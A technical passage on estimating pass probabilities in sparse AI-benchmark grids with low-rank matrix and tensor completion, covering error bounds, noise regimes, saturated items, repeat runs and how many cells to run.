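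For example, in a full grid of 100 models and 1,000 items with r = 3 and α = 1, the hardest matrices have a rank of about 17 and latent values no larger than about 0.43, so all pass probabilities lie between about 40% and 60%. This case can't arise if benchmark results depend only on three strong abilities, so the faster rate applies. But if a dozen minor skills each move the pass probabilities by a few percentage points, the square-root rate is the safer guide.

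A formula with a faster rate also doesn't always give a smaller value. For this grid, leaving out the constants, Klopp and colleagues' formula gives 0.21 and Davenport and colleagues' gives 0.18, because the first includes a logarithm that multiplies its value by seven. With ten times as many models and items, the values are 0.028 and 0.057.

### Free parameters divided by results

A rank-r matrix with d₁ models and d₂ items needs r numbers for each model and r for each item, or r(d₁ + d₂) in total. Some of these are redundant, because the r patterns can be replaced with mixtures of themselves without changing the matrix. Specifying such a mixture takes r² numbers, so Wang and Li count r(d₁ + d₂) − r² free parameters. For 100 models, 1,000 items and rank three, this gives 3,291.

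Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the exact-rank error is this count divided by the number of results. Sambasivan and Haupt study a further structure that lowers the count, in which one of the two sets of numbers is mostly zeros. This would happen if each item drew on only a few of the skills. With 100 models, 1,000 items and five skills, a general rank-five matrix has 5,500 numbers before any adjustment. If each item draws on a single skill, only 1,500 can be nonzero, and the lower bound on the error falls by nearly three quarters.

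Wang and Li's proof of their upper bound shows where the ratio comes from. Like the proof by Bhaskar and Javanmard, it compares the slope of the log-likelihood at the true latent values with its curvature. With the logistic link and σ = 1, the slope in each cell is the result minus the pass probability, the same quantity that drove the update of model B's ability. At the true values it is zero on average, so the table of slopes is pure noise. Let D be the table of differences between the fit and the truth, and ‖D‖ the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Moving from the truth to the fit changes the log-likelihood by at most

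G · ‖D‖ − (γ/2) · ‖D‖²

G measures how closely a low-rank table can line up with the noise, and γ is the smallest curvature in any cell, which is the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the logistic case. The fit's likelihood is at least as high as the truth's, so this expression can't be negative, which means ‖D‖ is at most 2G/γ.

A low rank keeps G small. Suppose all pass probabilities in the grid of 100 AI models and 1,000 items are 50%. The square root of the sum of squares of the noise is then about 158, but the strongest single pattern in the noise has a strength of about 21. A statistical model that can change each cell separately could fit all of the noise, while a rank-three model can fit only a small part. In general, G² grows like r(d₁ + d₂). Dividing this by the d₁·d₂ cells of a full grid gives roughly the number of free parameters per result.

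The alternating algorithm can stop at a local maximum instead of the best fit. That local maximum has the same error guarantee as the best fit if its likelihood is at least as high as that of the true latent tensor, because the proof relies only on this condition. In Wang and Li's simulations, the algorithm typically met it.

Wang and Li prove the lower bound with a family of latent tensors whose entries are all either zero or the same small value. With rank three and 1,000 items, the family has more than 2³⁷⁵ members, any two of which differ in many cells. If the value is small enough, every member produces results that look almost like coin tosses. The information in one result grows with the square of the value, so n results aren't enough to identify the right member unless that square exceeds roughly the rank times the largest dimension, divided by n. Below that level, every estimator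 mistakes some members for others, which makes an error the size of the distance between them unavoidable.

### What a third dimension adds

For a tensor with K dimensions of sizes d₁ to d_K and rank R, Wang and Li's upper bound is

root mean squared error ≤ constant · √( R^(K−1) · (d₁ + … + d_K) / (d₁ · … · d_K) )

Their lower bound is a constant times √( R·d_max / (d₁ · … · d_K) ), where d_max is the largest dimension. It applies when the rank R is no larger than the smallest dimension, so with five prompt settings it covers ranks up to five. For a fixed rank, the upper and lower bounds shrink at the same rate, because the sum of the dimensions is at most K times the largest.

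For a three-way grid of rank R, the upper bound on the mean squared error grows with R² and the lower bound with R. The number of free parameters, R(d₁ + … + d_K − K + 1), also grows with R, which suggests that the lower bound is closer to the truth. The extra factor of R in the upper bound comes from the step in the proof where Wang and Li bound G using the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm of a rank-R matrix is at most √R times the square root of the sum of its squared entries, but for a three-way tensor their bound uses R instead of √R.

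The tensor count has a smaller subtraction than the matrix count because only scale can move between the tensor's dimensions, not mixtures of patterns. The table compares the counts at rank three for a grid with five prompt settings and for two ways of flattening it into a matrix.

| Grid | Cells | Free parameters | Cells per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 models × 1,000 items, one prompt setting | 100,000 | 3,291 | 30 |
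| 100 models × 1,000 items × 5 prompt settings | 500,000 | 3,309 | 151 |
| Flattened, each model–prompt pair as a separate model | 500,000 | 4,491 | 111 |
| Flattened, each item–prompt pair as a separate item | 500,000 | 15,291 | 33 |

If the low-rank assumption holds, four more prompt settings add 400,000 cells but only 18 parameters. An evaluator who treats each model–prompt pair as a separate model still gets most of this gain. The tensor form matters more when all the dimensions are large. In a d × d × d grid, Wang and Li's root mean squared error shrinks like 1/d, compared with 1/√d for the flattened grid.

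These tensor bounds apply only to a grid with no empty cells. They describe how well the method estimates the pass probability behind each recorded result, but don't directly cover predictions of unrecorded results.

Ghadermarzy, Plan and Yılmaz (2018), in *Learning tensors from partial binary measurements*, allow empty cells. They limit the M-norm instead of the rank. The M-norm is the smallest factor by which an average of rank-one tensors with entries of +1 and −1 must be multiplied to produce the latent tensor. For n results from a tensor with K dimensions of size d, their bound on the mean squared error is of order √(K·d/n), multiplied by a power of the rank r. For a three-way tensor that factor is r³, or 27 at rank three. They believe this power is too high, because the same argument gives r^1.5 for matrices, where √r is possible.

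As in the matrix case, the square root appears because the M-norm class also contains tensors that aren't exactly low-rank. Ghadermarzy and colleagues prove a lower bound for their class that matches in its dependence on the grid size and the M-norm. For tensors of exactly low rank, they expect d/n instead of √(d/n), but leave the lower bound to future work. They know of no algorithm that solves the M-norm problem, so their experiments use a related, non-convex measure. In simulated 30 × 30 × 30 grids with 30% as many results as cells, the average error with this measure was a sixth to a quarter of the error from flattening the grid and using the nuclear norm.

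The matrix case gives a lower bound for exact rank and missing cells. If the prompt makes no difference, a three-way grid is a matrix of models and items in which some cells have several results. A tensor method must handle this case, so by Klopp and colleagues' lower bound for matrices, its worst-case mean squared error can't shrink faster than R·d_max/n.

An upper bound on the error is harder to find. Lee and Wang (2020) come closest in *Tensor denoising and completion based on ordinal observations*. They study ordered categories, such as ratings from 1 to 5, with pass/fail as the two-category case, and prove that their rank-limited estimator is minimax optimal for low-rank tensors. They also show that when cells are missing, the estimator recovers the latent tensor more and more accurately as the grid grows, even if the number of results grows only slightly faster than K·d. In November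 2026, *A Structured Levenberg–Marquardt Method for Binary Tensor Completion* still cited Wang and Li for accuracy guarantees on binary tensors.

### Average error and single-cell error

An evaluator can use these rates to judge how the error would change with more results or more factors, but not to find its size in a particular grid, because the constants are either unspecified or far from realistic. In Wang and Li's proof, the constant in the lower bound is 1/88², or about 0.00013. For a full grid of 100 models, 1,000 items and five prompt settings, at rank three and σ = 1, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the worst-case root mean squared error is at least 0.00001. An evaluator needs a held-out test to find out how large the error is now.

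Even a known average error would not tell us the error in any single cell. Suppose the mean squared error in log-odds over 100 models and 1,000 items is 0.01, so the squared errors add up to 1,000. Every log-odds value could be off by 0.1. Alternatively, all the error could belong to one model, with its log-odds off by 1 on each of the 1,000 items, so that the method predicts 50% where the true probability is 73%. A new model with few results is a likely place for such errors, and it is often the model the evaluator cares about most.

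The average may also give the empty cells too little weight. Ghadermarzy and colleagues' basic bound weights each cell's squared error by its chance of being run, so large errors in rarely run cells hardly affect the average. *Low Rank Matrix Completion with Exponential Family Noise* bounds the unweighted average, but the main term of its bound becomes 100 times larger if the least likely cell has a tenth of the average chance of being run. The bound doesn't apply if some cells have no chance of being run, as when a developer never runs its models on a rival's benchmark.

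Low rank and a signal bound alone can't guarantee accuracy in every cell. Davenport and colleagues give the example of a matrix with a single nonzero entry. Suppose that entry is 4, the grid has 100,000 cells, and nobody tests that cell. A method that estimates zero everywhere then has a mean squared error of only 0.00016, but it predicts a 50% chance of passing in that cell when the true chance is 98%.

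A guarantee for single cells therefore needs a further assumption that excludes such matrices. Chen and Li (2022), in *A Generalized Latent Factor Model Approach to Mixed-data Matrix Completion*, provide estimators with such a guarantee, called entrywise consistency, which means that the largest error in any cell, not just the average error, tends to zero as the grid grows. Their method handles binary, ordinal and continuous entries in one table, so it could combine pass/fail results with graded scores. They tested it on recommender data and on a large educational assessment, which has the same layout as a benchmark grid, with students in place of models.

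## Why some randomness in the outcomes is needed

The error rates above are for a fixed signal bound α and noise level σ. With pass/fail results, error grows when there is too little noise as well as too much, and with no noise the latent values are impossible to recover. If evaluators could measure latent values directly, less noise would always mean less error.

Suppose a model passes an item whenever the latent value is zero or more, with no random disturbance. Here are two possible sets of latent values for the same models and items:

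| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid X, model A | 2 | −2 |
| Grid X, model B | 1 | −1 |
| Grid Y, model A | 1 | −1 |
| Grid Y, model B | 2 | −2 |

Each entry is a number for the model (1 or 2) times a number for the item (1 or −1), so both grids have rank one. In both, the two models pass item 1 and fail item 2 on every run, so repeated testing cannot distinguish X from Y. Davenport and colleagues make the general point that, in a rank-one matrix without zeros, changing the row and column numbers while keeping their signs leaves all the results the same. *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) points out that multiplying every latent value by ten also leaves the results the same. Knowing the overall scale would not distinguish X from Y, because they have the same largest value and the same sum of squares.

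The Rasch model has the same problem. Without noise, AI models with abilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both pass every item of difficulty 0 or less and fail every item of difficulty 1 or more. The results can put models and items in order, but they don't measure the distances between them.

### How noise reveals size

With logistic noise (σ = 1) added before the cut, model A passes item 1 with probability 88% and model B with probability 73% in grid X. In grid Y, these probabilities are swapped. On 1,000 items like item 1, A would pass about 880 and B about 730 in grid X, and the reverse in grid Y. One run per cell is enough because the low-rank assumption lets similar items serve as repeats of one another.

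Engineers call this effect dithering, and sometimes add noise on purpose before rounding a signal. *Matrix Completion from One-Bit Dither Samples* (2023) compares Gaussian, uniform and discrete noise for this purpose. The noise has to come before the value is reduced to pass or fail. *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (2022) distinguishes this noise from noise that flips results afterwards, as a faulty grader does. A grader that reverses 10% of verdicts at random does so whether the log-odds are 1 or 10, so the reversals carry no information about the size of the log-odds.

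### Three ranges of signal-to-noise ratio

Wang and Li derive how the error depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, α/σ, for a full grid with K dimensions of size d and Gaussian noise. The table gives their rates for the root mean squared error, leaving out constants and the rank. The last column is for an evaluator who sees each latent value plus noise instead of a pass/fail result.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Pass/fail results | Values before the cut |
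|---|---|---|
| Far above 1 | σ · e^(α²/σ²) · d^(−(K−1)/2) | σ · d^(−(K−1)/2) |
| Up to about 1, but far above d^(−(K−1)/2) | σ · d^(−(K−1)/2) | σ · d^(−(K−1)/2) |
| About d^(−(K−1)/2) or less | α | α |

When the signal far exceeds the noise, the exponential dominates and more noise reduces the error. In the middle range, more noise increases it. When the signal-to-noise ratio falls to about d^(−(K−1)/2), no estimator can beat putting zero in every cell by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For a 50 × 50 × 50 grid this happens at a ratio of about 0.02, where all pass probabilities lie between 49% and 51%, so predicting 50% everywhere is almost right. A benchmark on which some models pass most items and others pass few is far from this range.

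Relative to α, Wang and Li's bound for the logistic link is smallest at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.5, where the most extreme pass probabilities are about 18% and 82%. This relative bound is proportional to (2 + e^x + e^(−x))/x, where x is the signal-to-noise ratio. The factor is 40 at a ratio of 0.1, about 4.5 at 1.5, 30 at 5 and 373 at 8. In Wang and Li's simulations on 50 × 50 × 50 grids, the error was also larger when the noise was very weak or very strong.

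The exponential in the table comes from an upper bound, and Wang and Li's lower bound doesn't contain it. But Davenport and colleagues' lower bound for matrices also grows exponentially with α, roughly as e^(α/2), while their upper bound grows as e^α. A better algorithm might therefore slow the exponential growth as the signal gets stronger, but can't eliminate it.

Wang and Li call the change in the formula for the rate between ranges a phase transition. In a grid of a given size, the error varies smoothly with the noise, and there is no exact ratio at which noise stops helping and starts to hurt. The boundary of the impossible range moves towards zero as the grid grows.

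### How much a single bit loses

In the middle range, both columns of the table have the same rate, so reducing each value to pass or fail makes the estimate worse by at most a constant factor. The loss is limited because noise has already blurred the latent values, so the extra digits removed are mostly noise.

The size of the loss in one cell follows from a standard calculation of Fisher information, which measures how precisely a result determines the latent value. With Gaussian noise, it gives:

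| Latent value | Pass probability | Information kept after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1σ | 84% | 44% |
| 2σ | 98% | 13% |
| 3σ | 99.9% | 1.5% |

When the latent value is zero, an evaluator needs about 1.6 pass/fail results to match one uncut value, but at 3σ the evaluator needs nearly 70. Graded scores, such as partial credit, are therefore likely to add most on items that a model almost always passes or almost always fails.

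### The cost of extreme probabilities

For the logistic link, Davenport and colleagues express this cost as a constant, β = (1 + e^α)²/e^α. It equals 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the most extreme pass probability that the signal bound allows. The variance of a log-odds estimate from n runs of one cell is roughly 1/(n·p(1 − p)), so β also determines how many runs such a cell needs:

| α | Pass probabilities | β | Runs for a standard error of 0.5 at the limit |
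|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% to 73% | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 4.7% to 95.3% | 22 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.7% to 99.3% | 150 | 602 |

At log-odds of 5, about four of the 602 runs fail, and those four provide nearly all the information about the size of the log-odds.

The bound on the mean squared error for the whole matrix is proportional to α·β, so it grows 148-fold as α rises from 1 to 5. Under the square-root rate, keeping the bound constant would take about 22,000 times as many results. The same calculation with the lower bound gives about 240 times as many, still far more than most evaluators could collect.

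METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, faces this problem when it measures time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly graded. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would pass only 98% of them, so its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

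### Good predictions without good log-odds

Extreme log-odds are hard to estimate, but evaluators often need only the pass probabilities. For the logistic link, Davenport and colleagues' bound on the error in these probabilities requires only the limit on the singular values. The bound has no exponential factor and grows in proportion to α, so raising α from 1 to 5 makes it five times larger instead of 148 times. Their matching lower bound holds even for an algorithm that uses the fact that no latent value exceeds α. For the probit link, the error bound still requires a limit on the latent values, because the probit curve approaches 0 and 1 too quickly.

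This bound uses the squared Hellinger distance between the estimated and true probabilities p and q:

(√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))²

If the true log-odds are 0 and the estimate is 1, the distance is 0.057. If the true log-odds are 8 and the estimate is 12, the distance is only 0.00025, although the squared error in log-odds is 16 times larger.

A fitted grid can therefore predict results well without showing how far a model's ability exceeds an item's difficulty. For example, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, which proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, uses nine reference models to set a Rasch scale for refusing harmful requests. Their abilities range from −0.76 to 1.05. A new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, had an estimated ability of 3.6 based on all the items and 4.9 based on an adaptively chosen subset. On an item of difficulty 0, these abilities give pass probabilities of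 97.3% and 99.3%, so the choice between them hardly affects the prediction. Adding 47 items selected to be hard for this model brought the two estimates to 3.3 and 3.1. Adding hard items worked less well for another model, phi-4, whose two estimates still differed by about 0.5 afterwards.

METR has the same difficulty with the strongest models. In March 2026 it evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

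### Items that every model passes or fails

An item that every model passes has no finite best-fitting difficulty. This is the simplest case of perfect separation, in which some weighted sum of the predictors is positive for every pass and negative for every fail. Doubling the weights then moves every predicted probability closer to the recorded result, so no finite weights fit best. As *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) recounts, Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that logistic regression has a finite maximum-likelihood estimate exactly when the data aren't separated.

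Candès and Sur proved in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) that separation has a sharp threshold in logistic regression with Gaussian predictors. As the numbers of predictors and results grow in a fixed ratio, the probability that a finite estimate exists tends to one on one side of a critical ratio and to zero on the other. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other link functions.

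Any of the regressions in the alternating algorithm can separate. Wang and Li suggest starting with a fairly large α and reducing it if this happens. The size of a latent value at the limit then reflects the evaluator's choice of α.

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation found such items in all four of its categories. Its nine reference models attempted 500 randomly composed items per category, 40 times each. In every category, the largest standard error of an item's difficulty was about a million log-odds units. This is effectively infinite, because the formula divides by the sum of p(1 − p) over the models, which is zero when every model scores 0 or 40 out of 40. The method keeps only items that at least one model passes in 20% to 80% of runs. This left 183 to 416 items per category and reduced the largest standard error to about 0.4.

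But predictions of hidden cells scored better without this filter. On a scale where 0 is the score for predicting 50% everywhere and 1 is the score for predicting each cell's observed pass rate, the unfiltered fits scored between 0.58 and 0.83 and the filtered ones between 0.35 and 0.58. The difficulty of saturated items can't be measured, but their results are easy to predict. An evaluator who wants to fill in missing cells therefore has reason to keep them, while one who wants to measure models should look for items with a pass probability near 50%.

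Predictions from saturated items are reliable only for models similar to those already tested. If a model fails an item 40 times out of 40, its pass probability is probably below 7%, which means log-odds below about −2.6. Suppose a new model's log-odds are 3 higher. If the old model was close to that limit, the new one might pass about 60% of the time, but if the old model's log-odds were −10, it might pass only 0.1% of the time.

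### Deterministic decoding

Zhou and colleagues note that the variation between runs approaches zero as the sampling temperature does. If a model always gives the same answer to an item, its pass probability is 0 or 1 and repeated runs add no information. A low-rank fit to such data can still give finite log-odds, because models rarely pass items in perfect order of difficulty. A model may fail an easy item because of an odd phrase, and pass a hard one that its training happened to cover. These irregularities take the place of random variation between runs, so a fitted probability of 73% means that the model passes about 73% of items with those log-odds, not that it would pass this item on 73% of runs.

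Much of the apparent randomness in benchmark data is of this kind. Nguyen and Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models. If a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, and all runs were independent, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all fails. In fact, 83% were. Repeats of the same cell are therefore partly redundant, and Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives them less weight.

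Evaluators can't freely adjust the temperature to get a convenient amount of noise, because lowering it changes the behaviour they are evaluating. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Miller on this point.

### Repeats or new cells

Repeated runs provide information that single runs can't. A model that always passes half the items in a group and never passes the other half has the same average score as one with a 50% chance on each item. But two runs of the same item both succeed 50% of the time for the first model and 25% of the time for the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses this difference to study whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Single-run results can be consistent with either answer, but pairs of runs can distinguish them under further assumptions, including that the runs are conditionally independent. Runs that share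 a batch or use nearly deterministic decoding tend to agree too often, which biases the estimate towards a rising risk.

Repeated runs also help expose errors in the fitted model. In Dynamic Boundary Evaluation's standard check, the average squared residual should be about 1 when the model fits. If the model predicts a 50% chance of passing but the true chance is 80%, the average rises to only about 1.4 with one run, which is within the usual acceptance range, but to about 15 with 40 runs.

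For estimating an average score, new items are usually worth more. Zhou and colleagues split the variance of the score into two parts:

variance = (variance between items + variance between runs / runs per item) / number of items

In their programming benchmark, the variance between runs was about a third of the variance between items for the median model. Running every problem twice instead of once would narrow the confidence interval by about 7%, and even unlimited repeats would narrow it by only 14%, while doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%. These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and repeats would help more if more problems were moderately difficult.

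The best split between new problems and repeated runs also depends on cost. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeats become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much. In a sparse grid the items already exist, so filling an empty cell usually costs no more than repeating a filled one. Filling the empty cell is therefore usually better, unless the evaluator needs the pass probability of a cell that has already been run.

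*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls. Repeating each call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a pilot study, which used all the available items before varying the prompt. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) also recommends a pilot, with 100 items and ten runs of each. It follows Miller's rule of adding runs only until the variance between runs, divided by the number of runs, is far below the variance between items. With Zhou and colleagues' median figures, the divided variance is 34% of the variance between items after one run and 11% after three.

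When many repeats are needed, an evaluator can save runs by starting with a few. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation first runs each cell 14 times and drops any item on which every model either passed all 14 runs or failed all 14. It then runs the remaining items another 26 times. An item on which one model has a 20% pass probability and the others never pass has a 4.4% chance of being dropped by mistake. The estimated saving averages 15% of all runs and reaches a third for instruction-following items, many of which are too hard for all nine models.

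## How many cells must be run

An evaluator must run enough cells to predict the rest, and how many is enough depends on three thresholds. The results must outnumber the model's free parameters. Every row and column needs some results, which takes more cells if the evaluator picks them at random. With three dimensions, every fast algorithm with a proven guarantee also needs far more results than the best possible method would.

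An evaluator needs to run at least as many cells as the matrix has free parameters. A rank-three matrix of 100 models and 1,000 items has 3,291, so infinitely many rank-three matrices would generally fit 3,000 exact latent values. Pass/fail results carry much less information than exact latent values, so an evaluator needs several times as many results as parameters.

Random sampling also leaves some items with no results. If items average five results each, about 0.7% have none. With 10,000 items, the average has to reach 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, before the expected number of empty items falls to one. Many of the theorems include a logarithm for this reason. Stephan and Zhu (2023), in *A non-backtracking method for long matrix and tensor completion*, describe the effect for low-rank n × n matrices. Efficient methods can recover such a matrix exactly from about n·log n random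 entries. With a fixed multiple of n entries, a small share of the rows is empty, which rules out exact recovery but still allows a good approximation.

Evaluators who choose which cells to run can avoid most of these extra runs by running every item the same number of times. Random sampling would need an average of about 26 runs per item to get at least ten results on nearly all of 10,000 items. The runs on each item should still go to a varied mix of models, so that the grid doesn't split into groups of models and items with no results connecting them.

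### Two real tables

Davenport and colleagues combine both requirements for matrices in one bound. For d₁ models and d₂ items, their full bound on the mean squared error is the square-root rate multiplied by

√( 1 + (d₁ + d₂)·log(d₁·d₂) / n )

Once n reaches (d₁ + d₂)·log(d₁·d₂), this factor is at most √2, and the bound simplifies to the square-root rate. The condition doesn't include the rank or the signal bound α, so meeting it doesn't make the error small.

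In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public benchmark scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, then reduced the table to 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The entries are average scores rather than pass/fail results, so only the number of filled cells is comparable here.

| | 84 × 133 | 188 × 316 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores present | 2,604 | 4,493 |
| Share of cells filled | 23.3% | 7.6% |
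| Free parameters at rank three | 642 | 1,503 |
| (d₁ + d₂)·log(d₁·d₂) | 2,023 | 5,540 |

Both tables have more scores than parameters, but only the smaller one meets Davenport and colleagues' condition. The larger one falls short by 19%, which matters little because the extra factor in the bound is 1.49, and it can be as high as 1.41 when the condition holds. A bigger problem is that the theorem assumes every cell is equally likely to have a score, but most of the scores belong to popular models and benchmarks.

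Zeng and Papailiopoulos made the smaller table by merging near-duplicates and then repeatedly dropping models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight. This improves coverage, but it removes the sparsely tested models and benchmarks, where predictions would save the most work. A pass/fail table of the same size would also need more filled cells, because a single outcome is much noisier than a score averaged over hundreds of items.

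The film-rating tests are a rough check of the condition on binary data. The condition requires nearly 39,000 ratings for a table of that size. The accuracy of Bhaskar and Javanmard's methods fell from about 72% with 95,000 ratings to about 60% with 10,000, about a quarter of the required number, but their results show no sharp threshold.

### The gap between possible and fast

A d × d × d tensor of rank r has about 3·r·d free parameters, so r·d results are enough in principle, ignoring constants and logarithms. But *Nonconvex Low-Rank Tensor Completion from Noisy Data* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that all the polynomial-time algorithms developed by then needed at least about r·d^(3/2) results, even without noise. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) For d = 1,000 and rank one, r·d^(3/2) is about 32,000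 results, compared with 1,000 for r·d. Flattening the tensor into a d × d² matrix and using a matrix method would take about a million.

The exponent 3/2 follows from how the fast methods start. Cai and colleagues flatten the tensor into a matrix, which for benchmark data would have a row for each model and a column for each item–prompt pair. They then compare rows two at a time, using the columns where both have results. If a share p of the cells is filled, two models have about d²p² such columns in common, so a model has about d³p² in common with all the others together. This number reaches one when p is d^(−3/2), or d^(3/2) results in total. With far fewer results, most models share no column with any other model and can't be compared.

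Cai and colleagues improve this initial estimate by gradient descent, in nearly linear time. Their method spreads its error evenly over the cells, so a small average error does not hide large errors in individual cells. It requires a fixed rank, patterns that are similar in strength and nearly orthogonal, and factors whose size is not concentrated in a few entries. Their theory also assumes that each observation is a latent value plus noise, rather than a pass or a fail.

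### Evidence that the gap is real

A slower method could use all the results at once by testing every candidate tensor against them. Barak and Moitra (2016), in *Noisy Tensor Completion via the Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem whose entries are all +1 or −1. In one version, each entry has a 7/8 probability of being the product of three of n hidden signs, and is otherwise set by a coin toss. In the other version, a coin toss sets every entry.

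An evaluator with a good completion method could tell the two versions apart by hiding some entries, predicting them from the rest and counting the correct predictions. Up to 15/16 of the predictions could be right in the structured version, but only about half in the random version.

About n·log n entries contain enough information to do this. With that many, no list of signs matches much more than half of the random entries, whereas the true list matches about 15/16 of the structured ones. But finding the true list by trying every possibility would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) lists when n = 100. Computer scientists call this a noisy 3-XOR problem. The polynomial-time methods known when Barak and Moitra wrote needed roughly n^(3/2) entries.

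Foster and Risteski (2019), in *Sum-of-squares meets square loss*, turned this into a formal limit on completion. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a 3-XOR problem of this kind with far fewer than d^(3/2) entries. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time completion method can guarantee that its squared error exceeds that of the best rank-one tensor by at most order d^(3/2−ε)/n, for any fixed ε above zero. A slow method can achieve r·d/n. Their fast algorithm achieves r²·d^(3/2)/n relative to tensors whose patterns are orthogonal, so its dependence on d can't be improved much if the assumption is right.

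Foster and Risteski's guarantee holds for any bounded outcomes, including passes and fails coded as +1 and −1. But with this coding, it bounds error relative to that of a low-rank tensor approximating pass probabilities, and low-rank log-odds don't generally produce low-rank probabilities.

Barak and Moitra's own hardness result is narrower because it covers only methods whose accuracy follows from a bound on Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the tensors a method allows can match random signs. They show that any such method that runs in polynomial time and needs far fewer than n^(3/2) entries would also beat the known algorithms for random 3-SAT, a much-studied logic problem.

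Neither argument proves that faster methods are impossible, since both assume that other problems are hard. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) adds another link by converting noisy linear equations into a completion problem for rank-one tensors with complex entries. Another approach is to test whether any low-degree polynomial in the data can solve a problem, and to treat failure as a sign that no fast algorithm can. In *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, Wein (2025) discusses how much weight this evidence deserves. According to *Statistical and Computational Limits for Cumulant Tensor Inference* (2026), recent counterexamples show that such failures don't rule out every efficient algorithm, although the approach remains a useful guide. In *Statistical Inference in Tensor Completion*, Ma and Xia (2024) study the same kind of gap for confidence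 intervals, and their simulations agree with their theory.

### The exception without noise

Without noise, the sign problem is easy. If we write a plus sign as 0 and a minus sign as 1, multiplying signs amounts to adding the bits and checking whether the sum is even or odd. Each entry then gives a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination solves the system.

*Simple and Nearly-Optimal Sampling for Rank-1 Tensor Completion via Gauss-Jordan* (Gomez-Leos and López, 2024) applies this idea to any rank-one tensor without zeros. The method solves one system for the signs and another for the logarithms of the absolute values. For a fixed number of dimensions, Gomez-Leos and López prove that about d²·log d random entries are enough and that any method needs at least about d·log d. They conjecture that their method also works with close to this lower bound.

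Elimination fails with noise because it adds many equations together. If each equation is right with probability 15/16, the sum of 20 of them is right only 53% of the time. *Solving exact and noisy rank-one tensor completion with semidefinite programming* (2025) likewise uses linear algebra for the exact problem but needs convex optimisation for the noisy one.

The exception is little use for benchmarks, even when a model's results barely change between runs. In a rank-one latent grid without zeros or noise, any two models would agree in every cell or disagree in every cell, whereas real models agree on some items and disagree on others.

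### A budget for ten million cells

Suppose an evaluator wants to fill a grid of 100 models, 10,000 items and ten prompt settings, and assumes rank three. The grid has ten million cells, and running 1% of them gives 100,000 results. The evaluator can fit a tensor, or flatten the grid and fit a matrix:

| Form of the grid | Free parameters | Results per parameter at 1% | (d₁ + d₂)·log(d₁·d₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
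| Tensor, 100 × 10,000 × 10 | 30,324 | 3.3 | does not apply |
| Prompts merged with models, 1,000 × 10,000 | 32,991 | 3.0 | 177,000 |
| Prompts merged with items, 100 × 100,000 | 300,291 | 0.33 | 1,613,000 |

Merging prompts with items is a poor choice because it leaves three times as many parameters as results. Merging prompts with models adds only 9% to the tensor's parameter count, and Davenport and colleagues' condition then requires 1.8% of the cells instead of 16%.

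This also means that, for such a grid, the gap between the number of results needed by the best possible method and by a fast one hardly matters. The gap is large when all the dimensions are large, but with ten prompt settings an evaluator can flatten the grid into a matrix and use a fast matrix method without needing many more results. For dimensions n₁ ≤ n₂ ≤ n₃, Barak and Moitra's fast tensor algorithm needs about √n₁·(n₂ + n₃)·r results, times the fourth power of a logarithm. Without the logarithm, this is about 96,000 for the example, roughly three times the number of parameters. The logarithmic factor is about 7,200, so with a constant of one, the full formula gives about 70 times as many results as the grid has cells. Barak and Moitra also describe their algorithm as far from practical.

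The gap would matter if an evaluator tested many more prompt settings. With 1,000 models, 10,000 items and 1,000 prompt settings, a rank-three tensor has about 36,000 parameters, but merging prompts with models raises this to about three million.

In the smaller grid, nearly 99% of the tensor's parameters describe items. Each new model or item adds three parameters, but a model adds 100,000 cells and an item adds only 1,000. The number of runs needed is therefore roughly the number of items multiplied by the number of results each item needs, and it hardly depends on how many models the runs are spread across.

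A 1% sample gives each model 1,000 results but each item only about ten. If the cells are chosen at random, about 27 of the 10,000 items have fewer than three results, too few to determine three numbers per item even if each result gave an exact latent value instead of a pass or fail. For the other items, suppose that only an item's difficulty is unknown, which is the simplest case, and that its pass probabilities are near 50%. Ten results then give a standard error of about 0.63 in log-odds, enough to move a predicted pass probability from 50% to 65%. Halving this error takes 40 results per item, or 4% of the grid. A model's ability, estimated from 1,000 results with similar pass probabilities, has a standard error of only about 0.06.

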